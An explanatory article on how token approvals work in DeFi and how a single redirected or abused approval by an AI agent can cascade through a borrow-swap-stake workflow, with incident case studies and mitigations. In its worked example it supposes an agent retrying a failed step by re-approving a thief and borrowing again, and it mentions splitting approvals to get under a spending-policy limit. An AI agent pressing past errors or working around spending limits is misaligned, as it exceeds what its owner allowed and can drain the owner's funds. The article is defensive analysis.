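# Redirected token approvals in multi-step DeFi workflows

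## Token approvals and the borrow, swap and stake workflow

A token approval lets one blockchain address move another address's tokens, up to a set amount. Decentralized finance (DeFi) consists of lending pools, exchanges and savings vaults that run as smart contracts. These are programs on a public blockchain such as Ethereum, and anyone can call them by sending a signed transaction. A DeFi contract usually needs an approval for the tokens involved before it can take a deposit or carry out a trade, so users grant approvals frequently, often without noticing.

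AI agents, meaning language models with tools and some access to a wallet, have begun to do this work for their owners. A single instruction, such as to borrow against some ether and stake the proceeds, can turn into seven transactions with three protocols, and each protocol needs its own approval. If one of those approvals goes to the wrong address, or to a contract that later fails, the loss can exceed the amount the step called for. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) stresses that blockchain transactions are final, so the loss can't be reversed.

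### What a token contract stores

Ether is Ethereum's native currency. Most other tokens on Ethereum are smart contracts, including USDC, which tracks the US dollar, and WETH, which is ether in token form. When a wallet holds 5,000 USDC, the balance is stored in the USDC contract rather than in the wallet, as an entry that credits 5,000 to the wallet's address.

Vogelsteller and Buterin (2015), in *ERC-20*, set out the functions that these contracts share. Ruaro, Gritti and colleagues (2025), in *Approve Once, Regret Forever*, boil a typical one down to about twenty lines of code with two tables at its core. The first, `balance`, lists how many tokens each address owns. The second, `allowance`, has two levels: look up an owner, then a spender under that owner, and the entry is the number of tokens this spender may still take from this owner. Three functions change the tables:

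- `transfer(to, value)` moves tokens out of the caller's own balance.
- `approve(spender, value)` writes `value` into `allowance[caller][spender]`. No tokens move.
- `transferFrom(from, to, value)` is the one a spender calls. The contract checks that `allowance[from][caller]` and `balance[from]` are both at least `value`, subtracts `value` from each, and adds it to `balance[to]`.

The owner names a spender and an amount when calling `approve`. The spender later supplies the destination, `to`, which can be any address. An approval therefore fixes the token (because the entry sits in that token's contract), the spender and the maximum, but not who receives the tokens, when they move or for what purpose. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval as a standing right that lasts until the owner revokes it. A well-behaved exchange takes exactly the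 amount of a trade and sends back the other token because its own code makes it do so, and the token contract doesn't enforce either step.

A spender can draw on an approval several times until it runs out, and a new call to `approve` overwrites the old amount. This creates a small risk when an owner lowers an approval, say from 100 to 50, because a quick spender can take the 100 before the change takes effect and the 50 afterwards. Vogelsteller and Buterin ask wallet interfaces to set the approval to zero first, but do not want token contracts to enforce this.

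### Why DeFi runs on approvals

Token owners use approvals to deposit into a lending pool because a plain `transfer` does not run the receiving contract's code (OpenZeppelin's *ERC20*, a widely used library of token code, offers an optional extension that changes this). If an owner sent 10 WETH to the pool this way, no code would run to credit the sender. With an approval in place, the owner calls the pool's deposit function, which transfers the tokens to the pool and records the deposit in the same transaction.

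Ruaro and colleagues give another reason. In some lending designs, the lender's tokens stay in the lender's wallet until there is a borrower, so the protocol must be able to move them when the lender is not available to sign. The lender could transfer all the tokens in advance, but could then lose them all if someone compromised the protocol. An approval is easier to undo, because the lender can revoke it directly through the token contract even if the protocol has stopped working.

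Whenever an approval runs out, the user has to send another approval transaction and pay another fee. Application developers avoided this by asking once for an unlimited approval, which sets the allowance to the largest number the field can hold, 2^256 − 1. OpenZeppelin's `transferFrom` does not reduce an allowance of that size. An unlimited approval also covers tokens that reach the wallet long after the owner granted it. In *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) counted 25.4 million approvals on Ethereum up to the end of July 2021 and found that 60% were unlimited, including approvals for a token's entire supply. All 22 applications they examined asked for unlimited approvals, and only 5 of 31 application and wallet interfaces let users change the amount. Because these figures are old, they are more useful for explaining how the habit formed than for describing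 current practice.

### Approvals by signature

Ethereum's *ERC-2612* adds a function, `permit`, that lets an owner approve a spender by signing a message instead of sending a transaction. The message contains the owner, the spender, the amount, a counter that prevents reuse, and a deadline. Anyone can submit it. The token contract checks the signature, the counter and the deadline, then writes the amount into the same `allowance[owner][spender]` entry that `approve` changes.

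The deadline is easy to misread. It limits when someone can submit the message, and once the message is in, the resulting approval has no expiry. You and colleagues illustrate this with a shopping agent that has instructions to pay a coffee merchant at most 25 dollars in USDC by Friday. The wallet signs a permit with the merchant's address as spender, 25 USDC as the amount and Friday as the deadline, so every field on the screen matches the instructions. Yet whoever controls the merchant's key next month, a thief included, can still move 25 USDC to any address. (A token named Stake is an exception: its version of `permit` creates approvals that really do expire.)

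`permit` works only for tokens whose contracts include it. To cover the rest, Uniswap, a decentralized exchange, built Permit2, a single shared contract that owners approve in the ordinary way, once per token. Uniswap's *Permit2 Overview* presents approving the maximum amount as the way to get the most use out of the contract. After that approval, Permit2 can move the tokens with the owner's signed permission. Uniswap's *Allowance Transfer* describes one mode, in which a signature creates an allowance inside Permit2 with its own expiration date, separate from the deadline for submitting the signature. Uniswap's *Signature Transfer* describes the other, in which each signature can be used only once. In this mode, the submission deadline also limits when the tokens can be spent, because submission and transfer happen together.

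The analysis by You and colleagues yields this comparison:

| What the owner signs | Who picks the recipient | Most that can move | When it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| `approve` transaction | Spender | Approved amount, or no limit if set to the maximum | Until the owner revokes it |
| `permit` message | Spender | Same as `approve` | Same as `approve`, once someone has submitted it by the deadline |
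| Permit2 allowance | Spender | Signed amount, or no limit if set to the maximum | Until the signed expiration |
| Permit2 signature transfer | Spender | Signed amount, once | Until the signed deadline |

The last row has an exception when the signature also covers extra data, called a "witness", that the spender's code uses to fix the recipient. The ordinary approval given to Permit2 is also a special case, because Permit2 can't use it until the owner signs something else. One such signature is then enough to give a new spender access, without a transaction from the owner.

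### The example, call by call

Suppose a wallet holds 10 WETH, worth $2,500 each, and 5,000 idle USDC. The owner wants to keep the WETH, borrow against it and earn a return on the borrowed money. The agent deposits the WETH with a lending protocol, borrows 12,000 USDC, swaps that for a staking token and deposits the staking token in a vault.

The WETH serves as collateral, which the protocol can sell off if the loan goes bad. With a loan limit of 75%, collateral worth $25,000 supports a debt of up to $18,750, so 12,000 USDC is well within bounds. Aave's *Health Factor*, from the documentation of a large lending protocol, gives the usual measure of how safe such a position is:

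health factor = collateral value × liquidation threshold ÷ debt

In this example, the figure is $25,000 × 0.80 ÷ $12,000, or about 1.67. If it drops below 1, anyone can liquidate the position by repaying some or all of the debt and taking collateral of equal value plus a bonus. If nothing else changes, the figure drops below 1 only if WETH falls below $1,500.

The calls below follow Aave for the lending steps and leave out minor arguments.

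1. `WETH.approve(pool, 10)`. The first approval, with the lending pool as spender.
2. `pool.supply(WETH, 10, wallet)`. The pool uses the approval to take the 10 WETH and issues 10 aWETH, a receipt token that represents the deposit.
3. `pool.borrow(USDC, 12000, wallet)`. This needs no approval, since the pool is sending tokens out. The wallet now holds 17,000 USDC and owes 12,000.
4. `USDC.approve(router, 12000)`. The second approval. The router is the exchange's contract for carrying out trades.
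5. `router.swap(USDC, stakingToken, 12000, wallet)`. The router takes the USDC, and the wallet receives the staking token.
6. `stakingToken.approve(vault, amount)`. The third approval.
7. `vault.deposit(amount, wallet)`. The vault takes the staking tokens and issues shares, another receipt token.

The workflow follows the same pattern on other protocols, though the details differ. Compound also requires an approval before a deposit (*Collateral & Borrowing*). On Uniswap, step 4 can be a signature instead. The agent requests a quote, Uniswap returns it with a Permit2 message if needed, and the agent sends the signed message back with the swap request. Closing the position later takes at least one more approval, so that the pool can collect the USDC repayment.

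If every approval matches its step exactly, the spenders use them up and all three allowances end at zero. An exact match is hard at step 6 because the agent learns the amount of staking token only when the swap goes through. An unlimited approval at step 4 would leave the router with access to the 5,000 USDC that wasn't part of the trade, and to any USDC the owner later sets aside for repayment. The receipt tokens, aWETH and the vault shares, also have their own allowance tables, so an agent can approve a spender to move them, just as it can with WETH.

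The `wallet` argument in steps 2, 5 and 7 sets the address that receives the step's proceeds. A wrong address there loses the proceeds of that call but, unlike a wrong approval, gives no one permission to spend tokens later.

### The agent that signs

An agent that can make these calls has a model that decides what to do, tools it can use, data sources it reads, a component that builds transactions, and a key that signs them. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng et al., 2025) defines the model's input at time t as a context c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t): the user's prompt, outside data such as web pages and price feeds, stored knowledge, and the history of past interactions. The model assigns a probability to each possible sequence of actions given that context, and the agent carries out the most probable one. Text from any of the four sources can therefore affect which approval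 the agent requests.

Products divide up the rest in different ways. Coinbase's *Architecture Explained* describes AgentKit, a toolkit that works with any model and separates "action providers", the tools that carry out particular operations, from "wallet providers", which manage addresses and sign. For borrowing and repaying, MetaMask's *Lend and borrow with Aave V3* has the agent look up the token addresses and request a ready-made transaction from Aave's API. If an approval is missing, the reply has the type `ApprovalRequired` and includes the approval transaction, which the agent sends before retrying. The model does not have to work out the spender's address, but it must still specify the right market and chain, and it could get either wrong. For example, the Aave pool address that MetaMask lists for Ethereum differs from the one it lists for Polygon.

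The model often has no access to the signing key. MetaMask uses the term "server wallet" for a backend signer that never exposes the key to the agent. According to MetaMask's *Architecture*, its own server wallet keeps keys in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a server's hardware. Before signing a transaction, the wallet may simulate it, scan it for known threats and check it against the owner's policy. On some chains it can also combine an approval and the trade that needs it into one atomic batch, so either both take effect or neither does.

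In ElizaOS, an open-source agent framework, plugins hold the keys and the model chooses when to call the plugins. Patlan and colleagues observe that hiding the keys this way does much less to guard against a bad decision than to protect the keys themselves. If the model requests an approval for the wrong spender and no check stops the request, the resulting signature is still valid.

### Redirected and abused approvals

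A token approval can harm its owner in two ways. A redirected approval goes to a spender the owner did not intend. An abused approval goes to the intended spender, but someone then uses it against the owner by exploiting a flaw in the spender's contract or taking control of that contract.

In December 2021 an attacker redirected token approvals by tampering with the website of Badger, a DeFi application, so that its users approved the attacker's addresses. Wang and colleagues put the loss at $120 million. In February 2021 a hacker stole more than $15 million through Furucombo by abusing approvals that users had given to the contract they meant to approve. The hacker took control of that contract through a setup step its developers had forgotten.

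Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction, but they separate malicious or hijacked applications from honest but vulnerable ones. They group UniCat, a 2020 investment scheme with a back door in its contract, with Badger. The two classifications differ here because UniCat's users approved the contract they had chosen, so checking the address against their intentions would have found nothing wrong.

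Ruaro and colleagues use a toy lending contract to show how token approvals can be abused. Alice approves the contract to spend 100 of her tokens and offers 10 of them for loan. The contract also has an `execute` function that forwards any call to any address, and its developer forgot to restrict who may use it. An attacker uses `execute` to make the lending contract call the token's `transferFrom`, with Alice as `from` and the attacker as `to`. The token contract checks the caller's allowance, and because the caller is the lending contract, which Alice approved, the transfer succeeds. The attacker can take whatever remains of the 100 tokens, including those Alice never offered to lend.

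When an agent asks for a signature on a redirected approval, the wrong address is already in the transaction, so checking it against the correct address can catch the problem. An abused approval may be correct in every field when it is signed, and the contract may not fail until months later. How much the attacker can then take depends on the remaining allowance and the wallet's balance of that token.

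## How one wrong approval spreads through the workflow

An approval covers one token and one spender, so if the agent approves a thief's address for USDC, the thief can't use that approval to take WETH.

It would seem to follow that a wrong approval for a 12,000 USDC swap costs at most 12,000 USDC. In a workflow it can cost more, for three reasons:

- Later steps can bring more of the approved token into the wallet, where the same approval covers it.
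- The thief may take borrowed money, which the owner still has to repay.
- The agent may respond to a failed step by approving or borrowing again.

The figures below assume that a thief controls the wrong address and that prices stay constant unless noted. They exclude fees and interest. The owner starts with 10 WETH worth $25,000 and 5,000 USDC, for a total of $30,000. Borrowing 12,000 USDC doesn't change that total, because the owner owes the same amount that the wallet gains.

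### The swap approval goes to the wrong address

Suppose the deposit and the loan go through, but at step 4 the agent approves the thief instead of the exchange's router. The wallet holds 17,000 USDC at this point.

If the approval is for exactly 12,000 USDC, the thief takes 12,000 and the allowance drops to zero. The owner still has $25,000 of collateral and 5,000 USDC against a debt of 12,000, for a net worth of $18,000. If the approval is unlimited, the thief takes all 17,000, including the owner's 5,000 of idle USDC, and net worth falls to $13,000.

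Over time, the most a thief can take through a single approval is

min(A, B + I)

where A is the approved amount, B is the wallet's balance of that token when the agent grants the approval, and I is whatever arrives later. An exact approval keeps A at 12,000. With an unlimited approval A is effectively infinite, so the loss depends on what the agent and the owner do next.

**More of the token arrives.** If the unlimited USDC approval dates from an earlier job, it exposes only the 5,000 idle USDC when the new workflow begins. Step 3 raises the exposure to 17,000, even though the agent signs no new approval.

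A thief can profit from the wrong approval by waiting. If the router still has an allowance from an earlier trade, the swap succeeds despite the wrong approval, and the workflow finishes normally. Months later, the owner asks the agent to close the position. The agent withdraws the staking tokens from the vault and sells them for roughly 12,000 USDC, which may sit in the wallet briefly before the agent repays the loan. The thief can take the USDC then. Limiting the approval to the exact swap amount doesn't prevent this, because the swap used the router's own allowance and left the thief's 12,000 USDC allowance unspent.

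The owner still owes the 12,000 borrowed USDC after losing it. The loss reduces the owner's net worth by as much as losing 12,000 USDC of savings would, but the owner also loses the money that was going to repay the loan and any staking income that might have covered the interest. At $2,500 per WETH, the owner would have to sell 4.8 of the 10 WETH to clear the debt.

The health factor stays at 1.67 after the theft because its formula includes only collateral and debt. An agent that monitors the health factor would see a comfortable position even though the wallet was empty.

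Instructions for agents rely on the health factor. Base, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, tells agents that use the lending protocol Morpho to check it before and after borrowing. Aave tells agents that use its tools to simulate a loan first and show the user the result. Both checks help against liquidation, but neither would catch this theft. Aave cautions that a clean simulation "says nothing about token allowances", meaning that a necessary approval may still be missing. A clean simulation also wouldn't reveal an approval that shouldn't exist.

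**The agent tries again.** At step 5 the router tries to collect 12,000 USDC and can't, because the approval went to a different address. The agent gets an insufficient-allowance error, and the obvious fix is to approve again. That is often right, as in MetaMask's routine for borrowing on Aave.

The effect of a redirected approval depends on where the agent gets the address for its next attempt. If it uses the same bad source, it approves the thief again, and a second approval for 12,000 lets the thief take the remaining 5,000, which empties the wallet. An agent still trying to complete the workflow could then borrow another 6,750 USDC before reaching the $18,750 loan limit, and another wrong approval would let the thief take that too.

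A single unlimited approval to the thief also covers the second loan, so the 6,750 USDC is at risk as soon as it reaches the wallet, even if the agent has since found the right router.

Both routes leave the thief with 12,000 + 5,000 + 6,750 = 23,750 USDC. The owner has $25,000 of collateral and $18,750 of debt, for a net worth of $6,250, down from $30,000. Exact approvals limit the damage from each signature but not the number of signatures an agent produces.

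This sequence is a worked example, and nobody has documented an agent following it from start to finish. How plausible it is depends partly on how developers tell agents to handle errors, and their advice differs. In its recipe for lending on Compound, the wallet provider Cobo tells an agent blocked by a spending policy to work out which limit it hit and retry with parameters that comply. An agent could satisfy a per-transaction limit by splitting one bad approval into two smaller ones. Base is stricter. If a simulation fails, the agent should report the reason and not submit the transactions. Aave falls in between, forbidding agents to build or sign past an error but letting them fix the arguments. These are all instructions to a model, and nothing on the blockchain enforces them.

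**The second loan brings liquidation closer.** It lowers the health factor to $25,000 × 0.80 ÷ $18,750, or about 1.07. The position can now be liquidated if WETH falls below $2,343.75, a drop of 6.25%, and ether can easily move about that much in a day. Before the second loan, WETH would have had to fall 40%, to $1,500.

Aave lets a liquidator repay up to half of the debt at first, and all of it once the health factor falls to 0.95 or if the debt or collateral is worth less than $2,000. Suppose the liquidation bonus is 5% and WETH falls just under $2,343.75. A liquidator repays $9,375 and takes about $9,844 worth of WETH, so the bonus costs the owner another $469. That is small next to the theft, but it is a tenth of the owner's remaining net worth, which the price drop has already cut to about $4,690.

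### A different permission goes wrong

The outcome depends on which token approval is redirected. If the agent redirects the WETH approval at step 1, the thief can take all 10 WETH, worth $25,000. This is the largest loss from any one approval in the workflow, but it causes no further losses because the agent can't borrow without collateral. The owner is left with 5,000 USDC and no debt. The swap approval was for less than half as much money, but redirecting it started a chain of events that cost $23,750.

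The thief has to act before the deposit. If the agent notices the mistake, approves the real pool and deposits the WETH, the wrong approval remains but the wallet has no WETH to steal. The risk returns when the agent closes the position and the WETH comes back to the wallet. Aave's withdrawal function has a field for the destination, so the agent could avoid this by sending the WETH to a different wallet.

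A redirected approval for the staking token at step 6 exposes about $12,000 and leaves the debt in place, as the exact-amount USDC approval does. Making it unlimited adds no exposure at first, because the wallet holds no other staking tokens. The vault shares are equally exposed if the agent later approves the wrong address for them.

**Receipt tokens.** aWETH is the receipt for the deposited collateral, and whoever holds it can withdraw the underlying WETH. The workflow doesn't require an approval of aWETH, but an agent moving the deposit elsewhere might grant one. Aave includes `permit` in its receipt tokens, so a signed message is enough to grant the approval, although Aave disables approvals for some receipt tokens that represent real-world assets.

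The loan limits how much the thief can take. According to Aave's version 2 documentation, a transfer of receipt tokens fails if it would leave the owner's health factor below 1. In version 3, the pool also validates these transfers, and the documentation gives the same minimum for withdrawals. A debt of $12,000 requires $12,000 ÷ 0.80 = $15,000 of collateral, which leaves $10,000, or 4 aWETH, for the thief. The owner's health factor is then exactly 1.00, so almost any fall in the price of ether would expose the position to liquidation, and interest on the loan could too.

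However, the thief can gain more than $10,000 by repaying the owner's debt, which Aave allows anyone to do. Each dollar repaid frees $1.25 of collateral, for a gain of 25 cents. By repaying all $12,000, the thief can take the full $25,000 and come out $13,000 ahead, which is exactly the owner's equity in the position. The thief may not need $12,000 upfront, because a flash loan provides money without collateral as long as the thief returns it within the same transaction. The health check protects the lenders by keeping the loan covered, but it does much less to protect the owner.

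Aave doesn't allow ordinary transfers or approvals of debt tokens, but it does let an owner authorize another address to borrow against the owner's collateral. According to Aave's *Credit Delegation*, the owner calls `approveDelegation` on the debt token for a particular asset and specifies the address and an amount. That address can then borrow the asset and keep it, while the owner owes the debt.

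Aave's *DebtTokenBase* contract stores the approved amount in the same kind of table as a token allowance. Each loan reduces that amount, and a loan fails if it would push the owner's health factor below the liquidation threshold.

If the agent delegates USDC borrowing to the wrong address after step 3, the thief can borrow the remaining 6,750 USDC. The owner's net worth falls to $23,250 and the health factor to 1.07. No tokens leave the wallet, so an owner who watches only token balances would miss the theft. If a large enough delegation is in place before the agent takes out its own loan, the thief could borrow the full $18,750. Aave also allows an owner to delegate before depositing anything, but the thief can't use that permission until the collateral arrives at step 2.

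The table compares these cases. Except for the first row, each starts after the agent has borrowed 12,000 USDC.

| What the thief can use | Thief's gain | Owner's remaining debt | Owner's net worth | Health factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WETH approval, before the deposit | $25,000 | None | $5,000 | No loan |
| Exact USDC approval | $12,000 | $12,000 | $18,000 | 1.67 |
| Unlimited USDC approval | $17,000 | $12,000 | $13,000 | 1.67 |
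| Unlimited USDC approval, and the agent borrows again | $23,750 | $18,750 | $6,250 | 1.07 |
| aWETH approval | $10,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 | 1.00 |
| aWETH approval, and the thief repays the debt | $13,000 | None | $17,000 | No loan |
| Right to borrow USDC | $6,750 | $18,750 | $23,250 | 1.07 |

### Permissions that cover a whole account

Some lending protocols also have a broader permission, usually for automation. It lets another address, often called an operator or manager, run the owner's account, so granting it to the wrong address can expose more than one token.

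Compound's *Account Management* describes the `allow` function in Compound III. The account owner names a manager and sets the permission to true or false, but cannot limit it by amount or asset. According to Compound, a manager with this permission can withdraw collateral or borrow, and can send the proceeds to any address.

An agent could grant this permission without realizing it. The main Compound III contract, Comet, also works as a token, so it has an `approve` function, as other tokens do. ChainSecurity's audit for Compound, *Code Assessment of the Comet Smart Contracts* (2022), pointed out that `approve` and `allow` change the same setting. A call that looks like permission to move one token therefore gives the spender control of the owner's collateral and the ability to borrow against it. ChainSecurity warned that users might not expect this. Compound accepted the risk and added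 notes for developers.

Comet's `approve` also accepts only two values, zero and the maximum. RareSkills' *cUSDC V3 (Compound V3) as a non-standard Rebasing Token, CometExt.sol* explains that lenders' balances grow constantly with interest, so a fixed allowance could never match the whole balance for long. If an agent's policy is to approve exact amounts, its first attempt fails, and the only nonzero amount that works is the maximum.

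If the example ran on Compound with the same loan terms, a hostile manager could repay the $12,000 debt and withdraw the $25,000 of collateral, for the same $13,000 gain as with aWETH. Compound's `supplyFrom` function also lets a manager deposit tokens from the owner's wallet and credit them to a different account, using the approval the owner gave Compound. If the owner had left an unlimited USDC approval in place for loan repayments, the manager could take the 5,000 idle USDC as well, for a total of $18,000. The USDC approval names the correct spender, and the thief could not have exploited it without the manager permission.

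Morpho's version is similarly broad. According to Morpho's *Account Management*, an authorized address can borrow, withdraw deposits and withdraw collateral for the owner. Morpho describes this as a basic building block on which developers can put finer controls, but those controls can fail. *Morpho authorization ignores the amount parameter*, a finding from Zellic's security review of Hyperbeat Pay, describes a function that accepted a borrowing amount and then ignored it. In the example, a user enters 1,000 USDC, but the function authorizes the operator to borrow as much as the collateral allows, which results in 6,750 USDC of new debt. Zellic rated this finding low severity.

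Other designs are narrower. In Aave's fourth version, outside contracts act on an account through "position managers" that the protocol's governance has registered. Aave requires a separate allowance for each asset before a contract can withdraw or borrow for the user this way, which limits a mistaken permission. Euler's *Operators* calls its system a generalization of token approvals, but an operator controls only the sub-accounts that the owner assigns to it. Euler, also a lending protocol, gives each address 256 sub-accounts. An owner could keep the agent's loan in one and long-term savings in another, so that a bad operator for the loan could not touch the savings.

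### The f(x) Protocol vulnerability

ChainSecurity's *f(x) Protocol* (2025) describes a real contract in which one approval exposed an entire position. The f(x) Protocol lets users deposit collateral and borrow a stablecoin called fxUSD. It represents each position's collateral and debt as a single non-fungible token (NFT), a unique token. Whoever controls the NFT can close the position.

To close a position through the protocol's router, a user sent two transactions. The first approved the router to move the NFT. The second called the router to close the position using a flash loan. The router repaid the position's debt with the loan, released the collateral, returned the loan and gave the user the rest.

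The router was supposed to close a position only for its owner. ChainSecurity found that an attacker could start closing a position of their own and trigger another flash loan partway through. The router did not distinguish between the two loans and skipped the ownership check, so the attacker could name someone else's position. If the owner had just approved the router, it would take their NFT, pay off their debt and hand the remaining collateral to the attacker.

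This would have been an abused approval, since the users had approved the correct contract. The approval covered only one token, consistent with the rule at the start of this section, but that token represented everything in the position. As in the aWETH case, the attacker pays off the debt because the collateral behind it is worth more.

ChainSecurity discovered the flaw on April 20, 2025, during its own research. It estimated that a single attack could have put more than $2 million at risk, but reported no theft. The f(x) team removed the flash loan integration that made the attack possible, and ChainSecurity published its account that June. The case is good evidence that an approval can expose a whole position. It involved no AI agent, but an agent would have sent the same two transactions as a person, with the same gap between them.

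### What stops the spread

If the agent puts the approval and the swap in one atomic batch and the approval goes to the thief, the swap fails because the router has no allowance. That failure reverses the approval before the thief can use it. If the batch also includes the loan, the failure reverses that too, so no debt remains.

This works only if something in the batch fails. If the router still had an allowance from an earlier trade, the swap would succeed and the wrong approval would take effect too. The agent might also have the wrong address for the router, and give both the approval and the swap request to the thief's contract. That contract could take the USDC and report success.

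A spender with an unlimited approval can take only the tokens the wallet holds. If the owner had kept the 5,000 idle USDC in a different wallet, the unlimited approval would at first have cost 12,000 USDC, the same as the exact approval. But this protection lasts only until more USDC arrives in the wallet, including from a new loan.

In the example, the only limit on the second loan is the lending protocol's cap of 75% of the collateral. A cap of 12,000 USDC on the agent's total borrowing would have kept net worth at $13,000 instead of $6,250. Credit delegation, described earlier as a danger, can provide that cap. The owner holds the collateral in a separate account and delegates 12,000 USDC of borrowing to the agent's wallet. Once the agent has borrowed that amount, a second loan fails unless the owner delegates more.

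The cap has to be in the contract, not just in the agent's software. ClawHub's *Agent Credit*, a security review of an add-on that lets agents borrow this way, found that the add-on did not fully enforce its own safety limits. The review recommends small delegations, a dedicated wallet, human review of loans, and revoking the delegation when the agent is idle. It examined the add-on's files without running it, so it doesn't show how often the limits would fail in use.

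If the agent stops when the swap fails, it never takes out the second loan. The owner loses $12,000 or $17,000, depending on the approval, and the health factor stays at 1.67. But stopping doesn't cancel an unlimited approval. An owner who finds an unpaid loan and an empty wallet might reasonably send USDC to that wallet to repay the loan, and the thief could take that too. The owner should revoke the approval first, or repay the loan directly from another wallet, which Aave allows.

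## The view that approvals should end with the step

Owners are supposed to revoke approvals they no longer need, but they can easily forget. Several token developers and security researchers would rather have each approval end with the step that needed it, so that owners have nothing to revoke.

*ERC-8255* (Salem, 2026), a proposal for approvals that expire, objects that an ordinary approval still works long after its owner has forgotten about it. *Temporary ERC-20 approvals* (2024), by Circle, the company that issues USDC, warns that someone could find a bug in a contract after a user has finished with it and take whatever the old approval still covers. Circle cites an estimate from revoke.cash, a tool for cancelling approvals, that about $417 million has been stolen through token approvals since 2020. Circle doesn't break the figure down, so it's unclear how much of that money shorter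 approvals would have saved.

The security researcher pcaversaccio goes further, writing in a reply to Salem's *ERC-8255* (moodysalem, 2026) on the Ethereum Magicians forum that approvals have always been "a bug and not a feature". The comment draws on three years of running SEAL 911, an emergency hotline for crypto hacks.

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how many users were at risk of theft in 2021 because of open approvals. They rated the risk as low if a user had an open approval but held none of the token, and high if the user held some. For the three most popular tokens, 97% of users faced at least a low risk and 22% faced a high one.

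An agent that tries a new exchange or vault every week increases the risk from standing approvals, because each one may keep its access to the wallet. But an agent also needs standing approvals less than a person does, since it can easily prepare a new approval for every trade.

### Exact amounts

The simplest remedy works with every token and wallet. For the swap in the example, the agent sends two transactions:

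1. `USDC.approve(router, 12000)`
2. `router.swap(USDC, stakingToken, 12000, wallet)`

The swap uses up the allowance. In pcaversaccio's view, the industry could eliminate "a huge amount of risk" this way without changing any token.

The agent doesn't always know the exact amount in advance, though. Circle gives the example of a trade that buys a fixed quantity of another token, where the amount spent depends on the price. Suppose the agent wants a fixed quantity of the staking token that costs about 12,000 USDC, and approves 12,120 in case the price rises by 1%. If the swap spends 12,000, the router can still spend the remaining 120. If the swap fails, the router can still spend all 12,120, and the agent may move on to another exchange without revoking the approval.

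A signed approval avoids the fee for a separate approval transaction. If a token supports `permit`, Aave accepts a signature for the exact amount along with the deposit, and presents this as an alternative to infinite approvals.

### Approve, use and reset in one batch

An atomic batch can clean up after itself. The agent puts three calls in one transaction:

1. `USDC.approve(router, 12000)`
2. `router.swap(USDC, stakingToken, 12000, wallet)`
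3. `USDC.approve(router, 0)`

If the swap fails, the approval doesn't take effect. If the swap uses only part of the approval, the third call revokes the rest. Because each `approve` overwrites the previous amount, the batch also cancels any unlimited approval the router had from an earlier trade. Nobody can act between the approval and its use, and the f(x) Protocol flaw depended on being able to do so.

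Until recently, most wallets couldn't do this. An ordinary Ethereum account is controlled by a key and has no code of its own, so it can make only one call per transaction, while a smart account is a contract and can make several. *EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) lets an ordinary account adopt a contract's code, and its first example of a use is batching an approval with the call that spends it. Ethereum activated the change in May 2025, according to *ACP-209* (Buttolph, Schlosberg and colleagues).

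To use it, the owner signs a message that names a contract, and from then on the account runs that contract's code. This is also a standing permission, but much broader than a token approval. The code has unrestricted access to the account and stays until the owner replaces or clears it, even if the transaction that installed it fails. Buterin and colleagues made it persistent to push users towards complete smart accounts instead of one-off scripts. They insist that wallets, rather than applications, choose the code. An agent that signed such a message for a thief's contract would put everything in the account at risk, however carefully it limited its approvals.

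Salem is also the first author of *EIP-5792* (Salem, Rosario and colleagues, 2022), the standard that applications use to request batches. It defines a request called `wallet_sendCalls`, which sends the wallet a list of calls. Salem and colleagues originally wanted every list to be atomic, but dropped the requirement so that ordinary accounts could use the same request. They warn that other people's transactions may run between the calls unless the wallet guarantees otherwise.

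Under Base's *wallet_sendCalls*, a wallet must execute all the calls or none if `atomicRequired` is true, but may send them one after another if it is false. Salem and colleagues recommend that a wallet stop at the first failed call. If a wallet does this and the swap in the three-call sequence above fails in a non-atomic batch, the reset never runs and the router keeps its 12,000 USDC allowance.

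Batching makes the unknown amount at step 6 harder to handle, because an agent that batches the swap and the deposit has to write the deposit call before the swap runs. Buterin and colleagues mention batches in which one call's output feeds the next, but a plain list of prepared calls can't do that. The agent can either use a contract that fills in the amount or deposit the swap's guaranteed minimum and leave the rest in the wallet.

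Wallets now support batching widely but unevenly. An application can check what a wallet supports on a given network. WalletConnect, which links wallets to applications, lists three possible results: `supported`, `unsupported`, and `ready`, which means the wallet can upgrade the account if the user agrees. MetaMask's *Send batch transactions* feature covers Ethereum, Base, Polygon, Arbitrum and several other networks. It executes batches only atomically and doesn't work for accounts that already run another company's smart account code. MetaMask recommends that developers use ordinary transactions when they can't batch.

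DustSwap's *One-Click Sweeps (EIP-5792)* describes a small application that sweeps several tokens at once and, in some wallets, batches their exact approvals with the sweep. In mid-2026, DustSwap kept batching off by default in MetaMask as a precaution. When a batch fails for technical reasons, the tool retries with the approvals in one batch and the sweep on its own, and then with each approval sent separately. This fallback lets the sweep go ahead, but it brings back the gap between approval and use.

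Instructions for agents differ too. Base's *Batched Contract Calls (EIP-5792)* tells agents to batch an approval with the deposit or swap that needs it, but doesn't require a reset afterwards. MetaMask's routine for Aave sends a missing approval as a separate transaction. Aave's own interface did not batch approvals with deposits in May 2026 either, as moodysalem complained on the forum.

Ethereum may eventually make batches part of the transaction format. *ERC-7902* proposes a way for applications to request batches through a planned transaction type that carries several calls.

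### Temporary approvals

With a reset, the agent has to remember the third call and put the right address in it. Shape, Melnik and Croubois (2024), in *ERC-7674*, propose a token function that makes the reset unnecessary. If USDC had it, the swap step would be:

1. `USDC.temporaryApprove(router, 12000)`
2. `router.swap(USDC, stakingToken, 12000, wallet)`

Both calls must be in the same transaction, so the wallet still needs batching. When the transaction ends, the allowance disappears.

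The function relies on transient storage, which Ethereum introduced in March 2024 and clears at the end of each transaction. Ethereum's specification lists temporary approvals as one use for it. Writing a value there costs 100 gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation, compared with 20,000 for a new value in ordinary storage. Circle estimates the storage cost at roughly 300 gas for a temporary approval and about 2,500, after refunds, for approving, swapping and resetting. The saving is small next to the base charge of 21,000 gas for any transaction.

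The cost adds up faster for contracts that approve one another constantly. xshape gave this as the original motive in *ERC-7674*, the forum thread that introduced the proposal. But Ethereum developers argue in a later proposal that transient storage is still too expensive, and they list temporary approvals among the uses that its price limits.

Existing exchanges wouldn't have to change. The router calls `transferFrom` as usual, and the token draws on the temporary allowance before the ordinary one. Circle contrasts this with ERC-1363, a 2020 standard that removes the need for approvals by sending tokens to a contract and calling it in a single transaction. ERC-1363 requires changes to both the tokens and the contracts that receive them.

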